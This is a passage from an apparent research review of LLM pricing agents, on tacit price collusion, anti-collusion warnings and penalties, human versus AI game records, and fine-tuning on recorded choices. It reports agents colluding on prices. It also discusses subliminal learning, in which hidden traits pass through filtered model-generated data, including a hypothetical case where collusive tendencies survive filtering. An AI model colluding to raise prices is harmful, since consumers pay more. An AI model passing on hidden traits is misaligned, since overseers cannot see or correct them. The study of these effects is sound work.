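### Telling agents not to collude

The instruction to avoid collusion included no guidance on how to do so. It cut the average price by 1.27 when both GPT-5-mini agents were patient and had full data, but by only 0.64 when one could not see its rival's prices. Two one-period agents already charged close to cost, so they had little room to go lower.

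With unequal data, the agents ended at 1.44, slightly below the Nash price, which is a sensible way to avoid collusion and still earn a profit. At 1.04, each firm earns only a tenth of its Nash profit, and avoiding collusion doesn't require such a low price. The two patient agents with full data may have treated "avoid collusion" as "keep cutting prices" and followed each other down. That is harder when an agent can't see its rival's price. The unequal-data runs also took an average of 623 periods to settle, compared with 294 for the two patient agents. With only five runs in each condition, this explanation is only a guess.

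These runs began without a record of high prices, so they don't show what happens when the instruction conflicts with one. A direct test would let two agents charge 2.31 for 100 periods before adding the instruction. If they kept charging 2.31, their record would have influenced them more than the instruction did.

### Written and enforced rules

A written rule changes only an agent's prompt, while enforcement also changes its profits. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested a written warning and penalties separately. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 and used Fish and colleagues' prompts, with seven runs in each condition.

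The warning was "This market is monitored by an antitrust regulator", followed by a sentence about possible penalties for sustained high prices. In the penalty condition, a program deducted expected damages from each firm's profit. It calculated these in three steps:

1. Multiply the part of the firm's price above the Nash price by its sales, and add 15 per cent of the result to a running total that shrinks by 10 per cent each period.
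2. Set the chance of detection. This starts at 2 per cent and rises when the average price index over the last 25 periods exceeds 0.2, or when the index has just gone up.
3. Multiply the running total by the chance of detection, and subtract the result from the firm's profit.

The agents saw only the reduced profit. Garra searched their plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they had recognised the regulator.

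In another condition, Garra added a third seller that chose a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 every period. The table shows the average price index, which uses separate benchmarks for the three-seller market.

| Intervention | Profitability wording | Undercutting wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Written warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Hidden penalties | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

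The penalties work much like shuffled payoffs. The instructions stayed the same, but high prices earned less than before, and agents with the profitability wording set lower prices. They must have responded to their results in some way, because the prompt contained no other information about the penalties.

However, the agents may not have worked out the most profitable response. At the monopoly price, the penalties would eventually reduce each firm's profit from 0.337 to 0.174, less than the 0.223 it would earn at the Nash price. But if the firms held a price index of about 0.4, each would keep 0.269. The agents ended at an index of 0.08, so the penalties may have disrupted their pricing rather than led them to the best joint price. With only seven runs, chance could also explain part of the drop.

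The warning seems to have worked less well than the penalties, but Garra's significance tests compare the two wordings, not the interventions. The gap between the wordings was significant without any intervention but not with the warning. With the warning, the gap was still 0.29 on the price index, and a real gap of that size could easily fail to reach significance in seven runs.

A larger study, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), found no reliable benefit from a written ban on collusion. Pairs of agents chose how much of several products to make. Firms in such a market can collude by each specialising in different products. The study compared a market without rules, a ban written in the prompt, and public rules that a program enforced with sanctions. Each condition had 90 runs, spread over six combinations of models.

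Enforcement lowered the average collusion score from 3.1 to 1.8 and the share of severe cases from 50 to 5.6 per cent. The written ban produced no reliable improvement. These results are stronger evidence than the smaller pricing experiments, but they concern firms dividing up products, and agents may respond differently when they set prices.

The three written rules had different effects. GPT-5-mini agents cut their prices to near cost, DeepSeek-V3.1 agents lowered them partway, and the agents in the product market showed no reliable change. The experiments used different models, games and wordings, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also told their agents about the enforced rules, so both the text and the sanctions could have influenced them. Testing Garra's hidden penalties and the written warning separately and together in the same market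 would show whether agents respond more to a penalty when they know the reason for it.

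## Examples from humans compared with examples from AI agents

A firm that wants to give its agent examples could collect prices set by human managers, or generate records by having AI agents play each other. No published experiment appears to have compared how language-model agents play after seeing human records of a game with how they play after seeing AI records of the same game, so the available evidence covers only parts of the question.

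The origin of the examples could matter because people and AI agents play differently and so produce different records. An agent might also react to a label saying who produced the examples, and a model may learn more readily from text that resembles its own output. The model processes only the text, so identical records without labels would have the same effect whoever produced them. Origin can therefore matter only through the label or through differences in the records, including ones too small for a person to notice.

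In several experiments, people and models played similar games. None of these experiments gave the records of play to another agent, so the statements below about what an agent would learn from copying each record are inferences.

### Three sellers who can talk

The most similar human and AI pricing experiments use a game in which three sellers each set a price and the one with the lowest price makes the sale. In *How much you talk matters* (Lee, 2020), people played this game for 20 rounds. They couldn't communicate in the first ten, and every group ended up at a price that left no profit. In the last ten they could send text messages, some groups before every round and others only before every second, third, fourth or fifth round. All the groups tried to raise the price, but only those that could text before every round kept it high, and they moved over time towards the price that maximises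 joint profit.

These sellers had a stronger reason to undercut than the firms in the two-firm pricing game. Suppose the game could go on indefinitely, the three sellers share a monopoly profit of M equally, and a price war would leave them with nothing. A seller that undercuts slightly earns almost M once, instead of M/3 in every round. Keeping the price high is worthwhile only if (M/3)/(1 − d) ≥ M, so the discount factor d must be at least 0.67, compared with 0.39 in the two-firm game.

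Lee (2026), in *Bertrand_AI*, repeated and extended this experiment with AI agents in place of people. Half the groups combined Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other half consisted of three separate sessions of Gemini. There were six communication treatments and 240 groups, each of which played 30 rounds. The data include every price, profit and message, along with a one-sentence reason for each price. Lee's description of the data gives no average prices, so it doesn't show whether the agents also needed constant messages to keep prices up. (It dates the runs to March and April 2025, before Claude Sonnet 4.6 existed, so the year is probably a mistake.)

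The human results show that "human examples" is too broad a description, because the same people set very different prices in different rounds of the same game. An agent that copied their prices from the end of the silent rounds would charge roughly its cost, while one that copied the late rounds of groups that texted every time would charge close to the monopoly price.

### Different models leave different records

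Records of AI play vary as much as records of human play. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, four agents that could not communicate played the four-firm version of the standard pricing game for 200 periods, with 20 runs for each combination of models. All four models came from their providers' cheapest tiers. When all four firms used the same model, profits depended heavily on which model they used.

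| Model used by all four firms | Share of the possible gain in profit |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 per cent |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72 per cent |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24 per cent |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

The GPT agents earned so little because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. An agent that copied them would therefore learn to overprice, while one that copied the Claude agents would learn near-cartel pricing. A firm that judged the records only by profit might mistake the GPT agents' low profits for a sign of competition.

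In markets that mixed models, Gemini opened with the highest prices and kept them highest, but it earned the least of the three models that colluded. Its rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts by lowering its own price. DeepSeek earned the most. A firm that used the most profitable seller's record as an example would therefore teach its agent to price just below a leader, and if every firm did this, no agent would be leading with a high price.

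### Partners who stay and partners who change

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people from an earlier experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues. The people and the models all played 100 rounds with the same payoffs: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defected, 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. The experimenters called the two choices blue and yellow so that neither people nor models would think of prisoners.

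| Players | Cooperation with the same partner | Cooperation with changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1 per cent | 28.5 per cent |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Gemma 7B | 93 per cent | 88 per cent |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28 per cent | 50 per cent |

People cooperated about half as often when their partners changed, which makes sense because someone they won't play again can't reciprocate later. The models did not follow this pattern. Falcon 7B cooperated in more than 87 per cent of rounds in both settings, and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more with changing partners than with the same one. Phi's cooperation rate with a fixed partner, 28 per cent, was almost equal to the human rate with changing partners, so comparing only averages could make Phi look human even though the settings differ.

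However, the two settings differed in more than the partners. With changing partners, a model with a memory played against one without one, and its prompt left out the history with that opponent. The prompts also described the model as "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies", so the models were asked to imitate people rather than pursue an ordinary business goal. Gao and Raffo ran no significance tests, and each model seems to have played only one game in each setting.

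Average points in this game depend only on how often players cooperate, so the models' mostly higher scores add no evidence that they played better than people. Two players who both cooperate earn an average of 3 points, two who choose differently average 2, and two who both defect average 1. The average is therefore 1 + 2c, where c is the share of choices that are cooperative. For people with fixed partners, this gives 100 × (1 + 2 × 0.561) = 212.2 points, the figure Gao and Raffo report.

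An agent that imitates examples could learn more from the human records than from Qwen's. The human records include both cooperation and defection, and how each player responded, so an agent might learn that cooperation depends on the partner. Qwen cooperated in all 100 rounds of its record. An agent that copied it would cooperate even with an opponent that always defected, and would earn nothing against that opponent. An agent that copied only how often people cooperate would also fail to adapt, because it would cooperate 56 per cent of the time with anyone.

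Larger models may also play uniformly, as Qwen did. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) divides earlier research into studies that found human-like behaviour in the aggregate and studies that found more capable models to be more deterministic. If the second finding holds in pricing games, records of play by more capable models may contain fewer price cuts, and so fewer examples of how a rival reacts to one.

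Human records may also contain conventions that models fail to use. Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4 in a game where two players gain by making the same choice but each prefers a different one. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a simple program that alternated, although it could predict the program's moves. It did better when the experimenters had it predict the program's move before choosing its own. A record of people playing this game would show turn-taking, which an agent could copy without working it out.

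### Learning how an opponent plays

Rock-paper-scissors allows a cleaner comparison because people and models can face the same opponents. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used existing data from 411 people who had each played 300 rounds against one of 15 programs. Four models then played 20 games against each program, with prompts that followed the human instructions. A win scored 3 points, a tie 0, and a loss −1.

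The simpler programs played by a fixed rule, such as choosing the move that beats the opponent's last one, 90 per cent of the time. If such a program splits its other moves evenly, a player who knows the rule can average about 2.65 points a round, compared with 0.67 for a player who chooses at random.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against these programs, mainly because they found the pattern sooner. By the end of the game, people won about as often as these models did. GPT-OSS-120B got worse as the game went on, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it couldn't make use of a long history. (Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, but GPT-5.1 did well too.)

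To describe how the players differed, the researchers had another AI system write short programs that predicted each group's moves. The best simple program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The one for Gemini counted how often each move followed each other move, and the one for GPT-5.1 kept a more detailed table. If an opponent cycles from rock to paper to scissors, each move appears a third of the time, so counting moves doesn't help predict the next one, but a table of which move follows which predicts it almost perfectly. These programs only describe the data, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that people or models actually reason this way.

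An agent could gain only by copying how the moves respond to the opponent's, since the right move depends on the opponent. Records of AI play would show that response earlier in the game than records of human play. In a pricing market, for example, a record might show a firm quickly noticing that its rival never follows a price cut. An agent that learned to notice this from AI records might undercut passive rivals sooner than one that learned from human records, and might also find out sooner which rivals punish price cuts.

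### Human bubbles and model prices

People also price assets differently from many models. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a market in which a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, cash earns 5 per cent interest, and every share is worth 14 at the end of 30 periods. The right price is 14 throughout, because the average dividend of 0.7 equals the interest on 14 in cash. The researchers ran 19 markets with only people, three with each of six models, and three that mixed the models, but none with people and models together.

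| Traders | Typical distance of the price from 14 |
|---|---|
| People (average price over all markets) | 20.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |

The distances are square roots of the mean squared errors that Henning and colleagues report. Grok-2's markets had a bubble and a crash much like those in people's markets, but smaller, and one of the three mixed markets also had a bubble. Three markets per model is a small sample. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

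An agent that copied the human record would lose a lot of money. Suppose it buys a share for 35, about as far above 14 as human prices typically were, with ten periods left. If it holds the share to the end, it will have 22.8 on average, including dividends and the interest on them. If it had kept the 35 in cash, it would have 57. It could do better by selling before the crash, but only if it had learned from the record when to sell.

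The human record is also a better test of imitation than Claude's, because copying it conflicts with the goal. An agent that pays 35 after reading people's trades has either copied them or bet that the price will rise further. Telling the agent that it must hold the share to the end would rule out the second explanation.

### A record also depends on the opponents

People change how they play when they face AI. Schneier on Security's *Human Trust of AI Agents* quotes the abstract of an experiment in which the same people played a number-guessing game for money against other people and against language models. Each player tries to come closest to a fixed fraction of the average guess, and the Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero. People chose significantly lower numbers against the models, mostly because more of them chose zero.

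Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, let some participants hand their pricing to a self-learning algorithm and gave others its recommendations, which they could override. The algorithm was capable of collusion but was not a language model. Prices in both groups were lower than when people set every price themselves.

The prices in a set of human records could therefore depend on whether the people had advice from an algorithm and whom they thought they were playing. A fair comparison of human and AI examples has to hold both constant. The easiest way is to have people and agents each play against the same fixed program, as in the rock-paper-scissors study.

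### Telling the agent about its opponent

Language models also react to descriptions of the other player. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a one-round prisoner's dilemma and a score for how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent. Only the score changed between prompts, and it didn't refer to any measurement. Each model made ten choices at each score.

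Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. With the score, six of them went from always defecting at 0 per cent to always cooperating at 100, and most of that change came at or before a score of 80. Other models reacted differently:

- GPT-5.4 mini defected whatever the score.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80 per cent, in 7 of 10 choices, then returned to defecting as the score rose further.
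- GPT-4o chose more or less at random, with a slow rise in cooperation.

Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B also cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but said it was unavailable. In later tests, the researchers calculated scores from the models' answers to moral dilemmas, science questions and other benchmarks. The choice of benchmark made little difference, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same idea as a difference between players rather than a similarity.

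This is good evidence that a label alone can change play, since no opponent's behaviour changed with the label. But the label described the opponent rather than a set of examples, and the game had only one round. The effect was also weaker with more than two players, which matters for markets with several sellers.

In their written reasoning, the models mostly appealed to their own payoff. If two players nearly always make the same choice, one player's decision to cooperate is evidence that the other will cooperate too. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, because neither choice causes the other. It counts as a reason under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory. Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic found, in its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

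An agent's choices may also depend less on what its opponent is than on how that opponent reasons. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reach the same conclusion, not on whether both players were the same model. When models in Kundu and colleagues' own tests read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they consistently rated it as high. Examples that include an AI agent's written reasons might therefore raise cooperation even without a label identifying the player as an AI.

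### What a similarity label could do to prices

Kundu and colleagues formalize this reasoning. Let b be the probability that the other player makes the same change if you change your choice. An outcome is stable if no player expects to gain by changing their choice, given b. This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium when b = 0, while at b = 1 both players choose whatever is best if everyone does the same.

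Their definition can be applied to the two-firm pricing game. If the firms can charge only 1.925 or 1.473, holding the high price is stable when

b ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (0.368 − 0.337) / (0.368 − 0.223) = 0.21

The grim trigger gives the same formula for the discount factor d when firms have only these two prices. Believing that a rival will make the same cut now deters a firm as much as an equal chance of punishment later.

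If firms can charge any price, the earlier condition for the Nash price gains one term, because with probability b the rival matches a small price increase and so sends some customers back. The condition becomes

(p − 1) × (1 − q − b × q) = m

where q is each firm's share of the customers and m is 0.25 as before. With b = 0, this is the condition for the Nash price, and with b = 1 it is the condition for the monopoly price.

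| Believed similarity b | Stable price | Price index | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.473 | 0 | 0.223 |
| 0.5 | 1.711 | 0.53 | 0.307 |
| 0.8 | 1.850 | 0.83 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 1.925 | 1 | 0.337 |

These prices are calculated, and no one has tested whether agents would charge them. They show that a false statement about a rival's similarity could raise prices substantially without any threat of punishment, at least among agents that accept this kind of reasoning. The same statement might not affect agents like GPT-5.4 mini, which defected at every score.

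A label on examples gives less direct information about the current rival. An agent that reads that copies of itself produced a record learns something about its rival only if the rival is also a copy. The label could still affect how much the agent trusts the record. A simple test of the label alone would be to replace "a previous copy of yourself" in the standard pricing prompt with "a previous human manager" and leave the agent's notes unchanged.

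### Learning from a related model

The best-known evidence for the third possible effect of origin comes from fine-tuning. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model to prefer owls, then had it write thousands of number sequences. They removed outputs that broke a strict number format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest, which had no visible connection with owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training.

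The effect generally required the model that wrote the data and the model trained on it to share the same base model. A model from a different family did not pick up the preference, and neither did a model that was shown the number sequences in a prompt instead of being trained on them. A record pasted into an agent's prompt is therefore unlikely to pass on hidden traits this way.

A simplified version of the researchers' mathematical argument shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change δ. On some input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly Jδ, where J is the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. One step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by

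η × Jᵀ × J × δ

where η is a small step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is η × |Jδ|², which can't be negative. Whatever the input, learning to reproduce the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst sideways. If the two models started from different weights, no small δ connects them and the argument fails.

Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced much of it to the few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. Leaving these places out of training mostly removed the effect, and small changes such as rewording the prompts usually did too.

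Price records are also sequences of numbers, so a firm that trains an agent on them could in principle pass on traits it didn't intend to. Suppose the firm generates the records with an agent that tends to collude, deletes every period with a high price, and trains a copy of the same base model on the rest. The copy might still become more inclined to collude. Human records couldn't carry a trait in this way, because people don't share a base model with the copy. The effect on pricing is a guess that nobody appears to have tested, and it may not occur there because each price also has to respond to a rival.

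Familiarity with the wording of examples may also matter. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) found that fine-tuning on answers written by a language model often worked better than fine-tuning on human answers, particularly for reasoning tasks. The machine-written answers were already more predictable to the models before training. Records with written explanations leave much more room for differences in style than bare lists of prices do.

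### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would vary who produced the record and, separately, who the prompt names as its source. Pairs of people and pairs of AI agents would first play the two-firm pricing game with the same instructions and number of periods. The experimenters would put all the records in one format, with prices rounded to two decimals and no written reasons. They would then give each record to new agents, telling some its true source and others a false one.

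The invented prices below show how to read the results.

| Actual source | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.60 | 1.68 |
| AI agents | 1.64 | 1.72 |

The AI label raises the price by 0.08 with either record, and the AI record raises it by 0.04 with either label. If the AI label raised prices only for the AI record, the agents would be responding to the combination. A third group with no label would show whether agents assume one of the labels by default.

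The experimenters would need to run this experiment twice, once with randomly chosen records and once with human and AI records matched for similar play. In the first run, the effect of actual source includes every difference in how people and agents price, while in the second it includes only the differences that the matching missed. Each human record should have an AI counterpart with a similar average price, a similar number and size of price cuts, and a similar response from the rival in the next few periods. Matching on average price alone isn't enough, since one record could contain punished price cuts and another no cuts at all. If the effect of actual source disappears after matching, ordinary differences in play explain it. One drawback of matching is that people who price like AI agents may be unusual.

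If final prices vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the price index, the experiment would need 32 runs in each of its four cells to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a label effect of 0.1. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between the label's effects on the two kinds of record would take about four times as many runs. These figures hold only if every run uses a different record or matched pair, because even a hundred runs based on the same two records would show only how agents respond to those two.

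The experimenters should also force the rival to cut its price to 1.66 for one period, because agents shown human records and agents shown AI records might charge the same average price but respond differently to a cut.

To run the same experiment with fine-tuning, researchers need to train student models from at least two base models, one of which also produced the AI records. If the matched AI records change only the student that shares their base model, the likely cause is something like subliminal learning. If they change both students equally, the AI records probably still differ from the human records in some ordinary way that the matching missed.

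## Fine-tuning on recorded or constructed choices

The examples for supervised fine-tuning can be choices that people made, or answers that researchers calculated from a theory of how an agent should choose. Most researchers who use human choices want to predict people, not to build an agent that pursues a goal. The two aims differ because the training rewards only prediction.

### Matching choices and earning profits

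Suppose a set of records contains 20 periods that followed a period in which both firms charged 1.925. In 18 of them the firm charged 1.925 again, and in 2 it cut to 1.66. If a model gives 1.925 the probability x and 1.66 the rest, its total loss on these examples is

−18 × log(x) − 2 × log(1 − x)

The loss is lowest at x = 0.9, which is the share of choices in the records that are 1.925. This model is the pure copier in the teaching formula for copying and instruction-following, with b = 0 and c = 1. Its average loss is 0.325 per choice, and more training can't reduce it unless the records also contain information that predicts when firms cut their prices.

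This calculation does not include profit. If the rival always charges 1.925 and only the current period counts, charging 1.66 every time earns 0.412, while the trained model averages 0.345. If the people in the records made mistakes, a more accurate model would reproduce more of them.

A good predictor can still help an agent play well if the agent responds to the prediction instead of copying it. In the Beauty Contest, players choose a number from 0 to 100 and aim for two-thirds of the average. An agent that expects an average of 36 should choose about 24. A model that copies its prediction of a typical person's choice will choose a number near 36 and usually lose.

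### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a general language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, is the best-known model of human choices, and both it and the dataset are public.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) describe the method and repeat it with smaller models. Each training text describes an experiment and then records one person's whole session, trial by trial. The loss counts only the person's responses, so the model learns to predict those and not the instructions or outcomes. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

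Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than models that psychologists had built for particular tasks, and it generalised to some new tasks. But these results provide little evidence about repeated games, because none of the six groups of experiments is defined by play against another person. The groups are decision-making, learning which option gives the highest reward, planning over several steps, memory, learning from corrected answers, and miscellaneous tasks.

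### Centaur in games

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) tested Centaur and 19 other models on records of people playing economic games, and on surveys and other tasks. In one test, a model read a person's earlier rounds in a game and predicted their next move. In another, it played the Beauty Contest against recorded human players and tried to win. Llama 3.3 70B provides a rough comparison for Centaur because it is closely related to the model Centaur was fine-tuned from.

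| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.3 70B | Best of 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicting a person's next move (0 to 100 scale) | 23.3 | 27.0 | 17.7 |
| Distance between predicted and actual distributions of next moves | 11.1 | 15.3 | 6.9 |
| Beauty Contest sessions won | 4 per cent | 6 per cent | 17 per cent |

Centaur predicted play in repeated games better than Llama 3.3 but won slightly less often. This fits the distinction between predicting play and playing well, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning made Centaur a worse player, because Llama 3.3 also won very rarely and isn't the exact model that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned to make Centaur.

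Across all the tests, Centaur ranked second at matching the distribution of human answers and 18th at predicting individuals. Its answers varied 93 per cent as much as people's did, compared with 53 to 70 per cent for the leading general models. A model with more varied answers can match the distribution better but predict individuals worse. Suppose people choose 20, 50 and 80 equally often. A model that always answers 50 is off by 20 on average, while one that picks at random from the three numbers is off by 27 but reproduces the distribution of people's choices.

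Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 649,394 examples from games, surveys and research papers. The models' match with the distributions of human responses improved by 46 to 63 per cent, but their predictions of individual responses improved by only 4 to 12 per cent. Training on recorded choices seems to teach a model what a population does more easily than what a particular person will do.

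### Objections to Centaur

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object to treating Centaur as a candidate theory of the human mind. The model was trained to give the same answers as people, so its success doesn't show that it reaches them in the same way. They call the mistake of inferring a shared process from shared answers the ascription fallacy.

Da Pelo and colleagues support the argument with the two-step task, a standard planning experiment. In some comparisons, other language models that had no special training on the task but could look up a description of its structure fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur. Binz and colleagues had also reported that fine-tuning made Centaur's internal activity more similar to human brain activity, but Da Pelo and colleagues found high similarity in models without that fine-tuning too.

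This objection matters less for forecasting ordinary behaviour than for predicting behaviour when conditions change, because a model that matches people for the wrong reasons may then stop matching them. For example, a model trained on stable markets might predict prices well until a rival cuts its price sharply for the first time.

A second objection is that Centaur uses shortcuts. Oh and Gobet report that Xie and Zhu (2025) and Liu and Ding (2025) found that the model kept much of its accuracy without the task instructions or with only the person's earlier choices. A manager who has charged 1.60 for ten periods will probably charge it again, so a model could predict this price without using the rival's price. Such a model would not help researchers study how managers respond to a rival's price cut.

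Oh and Gobet tested this objection with eight of their own fine-tuned models on 27 experiments. They removed parts of the prompt and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained. A score of 1 means the model kept all of that advantage, 0 means it did no better than guessing, and a negative score means it did worse.

| What the prompt contained | Score |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
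| Everything except the task instructions | 0.84 |
| The usual layout, with vague words in place of what people saw and what happened | −0.12 |
| Only the person's earlier choices | −0.26 |

The models clearly used what people saw and what happened after each choice, which in a pricing game would include the rival's price. The earlier finding about choice histories recurred in the two experiments shared by both studies, so shortcuts may work in some tasks.

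However, the low scores may exaggerate how much the missing information mattered. A model that lacks information can still guess, so one that scores worse than guessing must be confident in wrong answers. The models had never seen prompts like these in training, which could explain part of the drop. Training a new model on choice histories alone would show more directly how much those histories can predict.

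In another test, Oh and Gobet changed the order of earlier trials. The models' predictions hardly changed for an experiment with independent trials, in which people judged which of three objects was the odd one out. The predictions did change, as they should, for an experiment in which each offer of money depended on the person's last answer. Oh and Gobet accept that accurate prediction doesn't explain how people choose. They recommend using these models to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, so that psychologists can see how far their theories fall short.

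### Smaller models and new experiments

Centaur's size matters little for experiments like those in its training data. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. Fine-tuning reduced the average loss of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.731 to 0.528, which means the probability it typically gave to the choice a person made rose from 48 to 59 per cent. A fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters had a loss only 0.019 lower than the smaller fine-tuned model.

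Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur had a loss of 0.524. Models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters matched that loss when they had larger adapters, which let training change more of each model's behaviour.

Model size mattered much more in 18 experiments that were not in the training data. Eight comparable models had losses of 0.509 to 0.537 on familiar experiments and 0.788 to 1.033 on new ones, where larger models did better. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning on familiar experiments, but only three did on new ones. A researcher predicting people's choices in an unfamiliar market might therefore do better with a larger general model than with a small one trained on other human choices.

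Data from more people in the same experiments would probably not help much. Each time Oh and Gobet doubled the number of participants, the largest model's gain shrank, from 0.016 after the first doubling to 0.008 after the fourth. They didn't vary the number of experiments, which may matter more.

### Predicting one person across tasks

Psych-101 doesn't link a person's data across experiments, so a model trained on it can't learn how someone's choices in different tasks are related. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 601 people each complete up to six of twelve tasks. The three social tasks were a public goods game, an ultimatum game, and choices about dividing money between oneself and another person.

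Qwen3-8B was first fine-tuned on Psych-101, then trained to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's choices in another. For the social tasks, the loss was 1.065 when the model was given the same person's choices, 1.119 when it was given somebody else's, and 1.125 when it was given none. Compared with giving the model no choices, giving it the same person's choices raised the typical probability of the recorded answer by about 6 per cent. The gain is small, but the comparison with somebody else's choices shows that the model learned something about the individual.

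The gain was less reliable for tasks that Asano and colleagues left out of the second stage of training. Adding this stage to training on Psych-101 lowered the loss from 1.830 to 1.777 in the ultimatum game and from 0.870 to 0.865 in the public goods game, but raised it from 1.618 to 1.649 in the task about dividing money.

### Examples calculated from a goal

Human records teach a model whatever people did, including their mistakes. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, instead calculated the best choice for a chosen goal and trained GPT-4o on the answers. Their goal combines self-interest with the question of what would happen if everyone acted alike:

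(1 − k) × own payoff + k × payoff if everyone acted alike

At k = 0 the agent gives weight only to its own payoff, and Lu and colleagues call this agent rational. Their moral agent has k = 0.5, so it weights both parts equally.

The table applies this goal to a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Own choice | Other player's choice | Own payoff | Payoff if both chose this | Value to the agent |
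|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 1 | 5 − 4k |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 3 | 3k |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent cooperates with a cooperator if 3 ≥ 5 − 4k, that is, if k is at least 0.5, but it cooperates with a defector if k is at least one-third. An agent with k = 0.4 would therefore cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators, the opposite of tit-for-tat. This happens because defecting raises the agent's own payoff by 2 against a cooperator but only by 1 against a defector. The moral part of the goal doesn't depend on what the other player does, so it gives the agent no reason to return favours.

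Lu and colleagues used a version of the game in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. Each answer gives one choice for moving first, one for responding to cooperation and one for responding to defection. In their calculations, they assumed that opponents cooperate 33 per cent of the time when they move first, 28 per cent after cooperation and 11 per cent after defection. These are the average rates that 112 people in an earlier experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger expected of one another. Those people actually cooperated 30, 31 and 6 per cent of the time.

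One training example has the payoffs T = 90, R = 81, P = 38 and S = 34. The second player is expected to cooperate 28% of the time after cooperation and 11% of the time after defection. A first player therefore expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting. The rational agent should cooperate when it moves first, and defect when it moves second because 90 > 81 and 38 > 34. The moral agent should also cooperate when it moves first, but when it moves second it should return cooperation. This lowers its expected payoff, averaged over moving first and second, from 51.2 to 49.7. If both players used the same strategy, however, their average payoff would be 81 with the moral strategy and 62 with the rational one.

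Each agent trained on 400 such examples, all with different payoffs and the calculation written out. For 80 per cent of the examples, Lu and colleagues kept only payoffs for which the agent's best answer differed from the answers that other motives, such as altruism, would lead to.

### What the agents learned

Lu and colleagues then tested the agents in 50 sessions with six sets of payoffs. The table shows how often each player cooperated, in per cent.

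| Player | Moving first | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 31 | 6 |
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 97 | 98 | 2 |
| Rational agent | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Moral agent | 98 | 89 | 6 |

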